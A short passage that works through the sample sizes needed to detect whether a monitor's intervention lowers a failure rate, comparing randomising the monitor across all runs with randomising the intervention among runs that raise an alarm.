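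Suppose monitor B's intervention rescues half of the failing runs that raise an alarm and harms none of the others. The failure rate then falls from 0.1% to 0.075%. A trial that switches the monitor on for half of all runs would need about 440,000 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the operator instead withholds the intervention from a random half of the runs that raise an alarm and compares the two halves, about 200 alarms are enough. Monitor B raises that many in about 136,000 runs.
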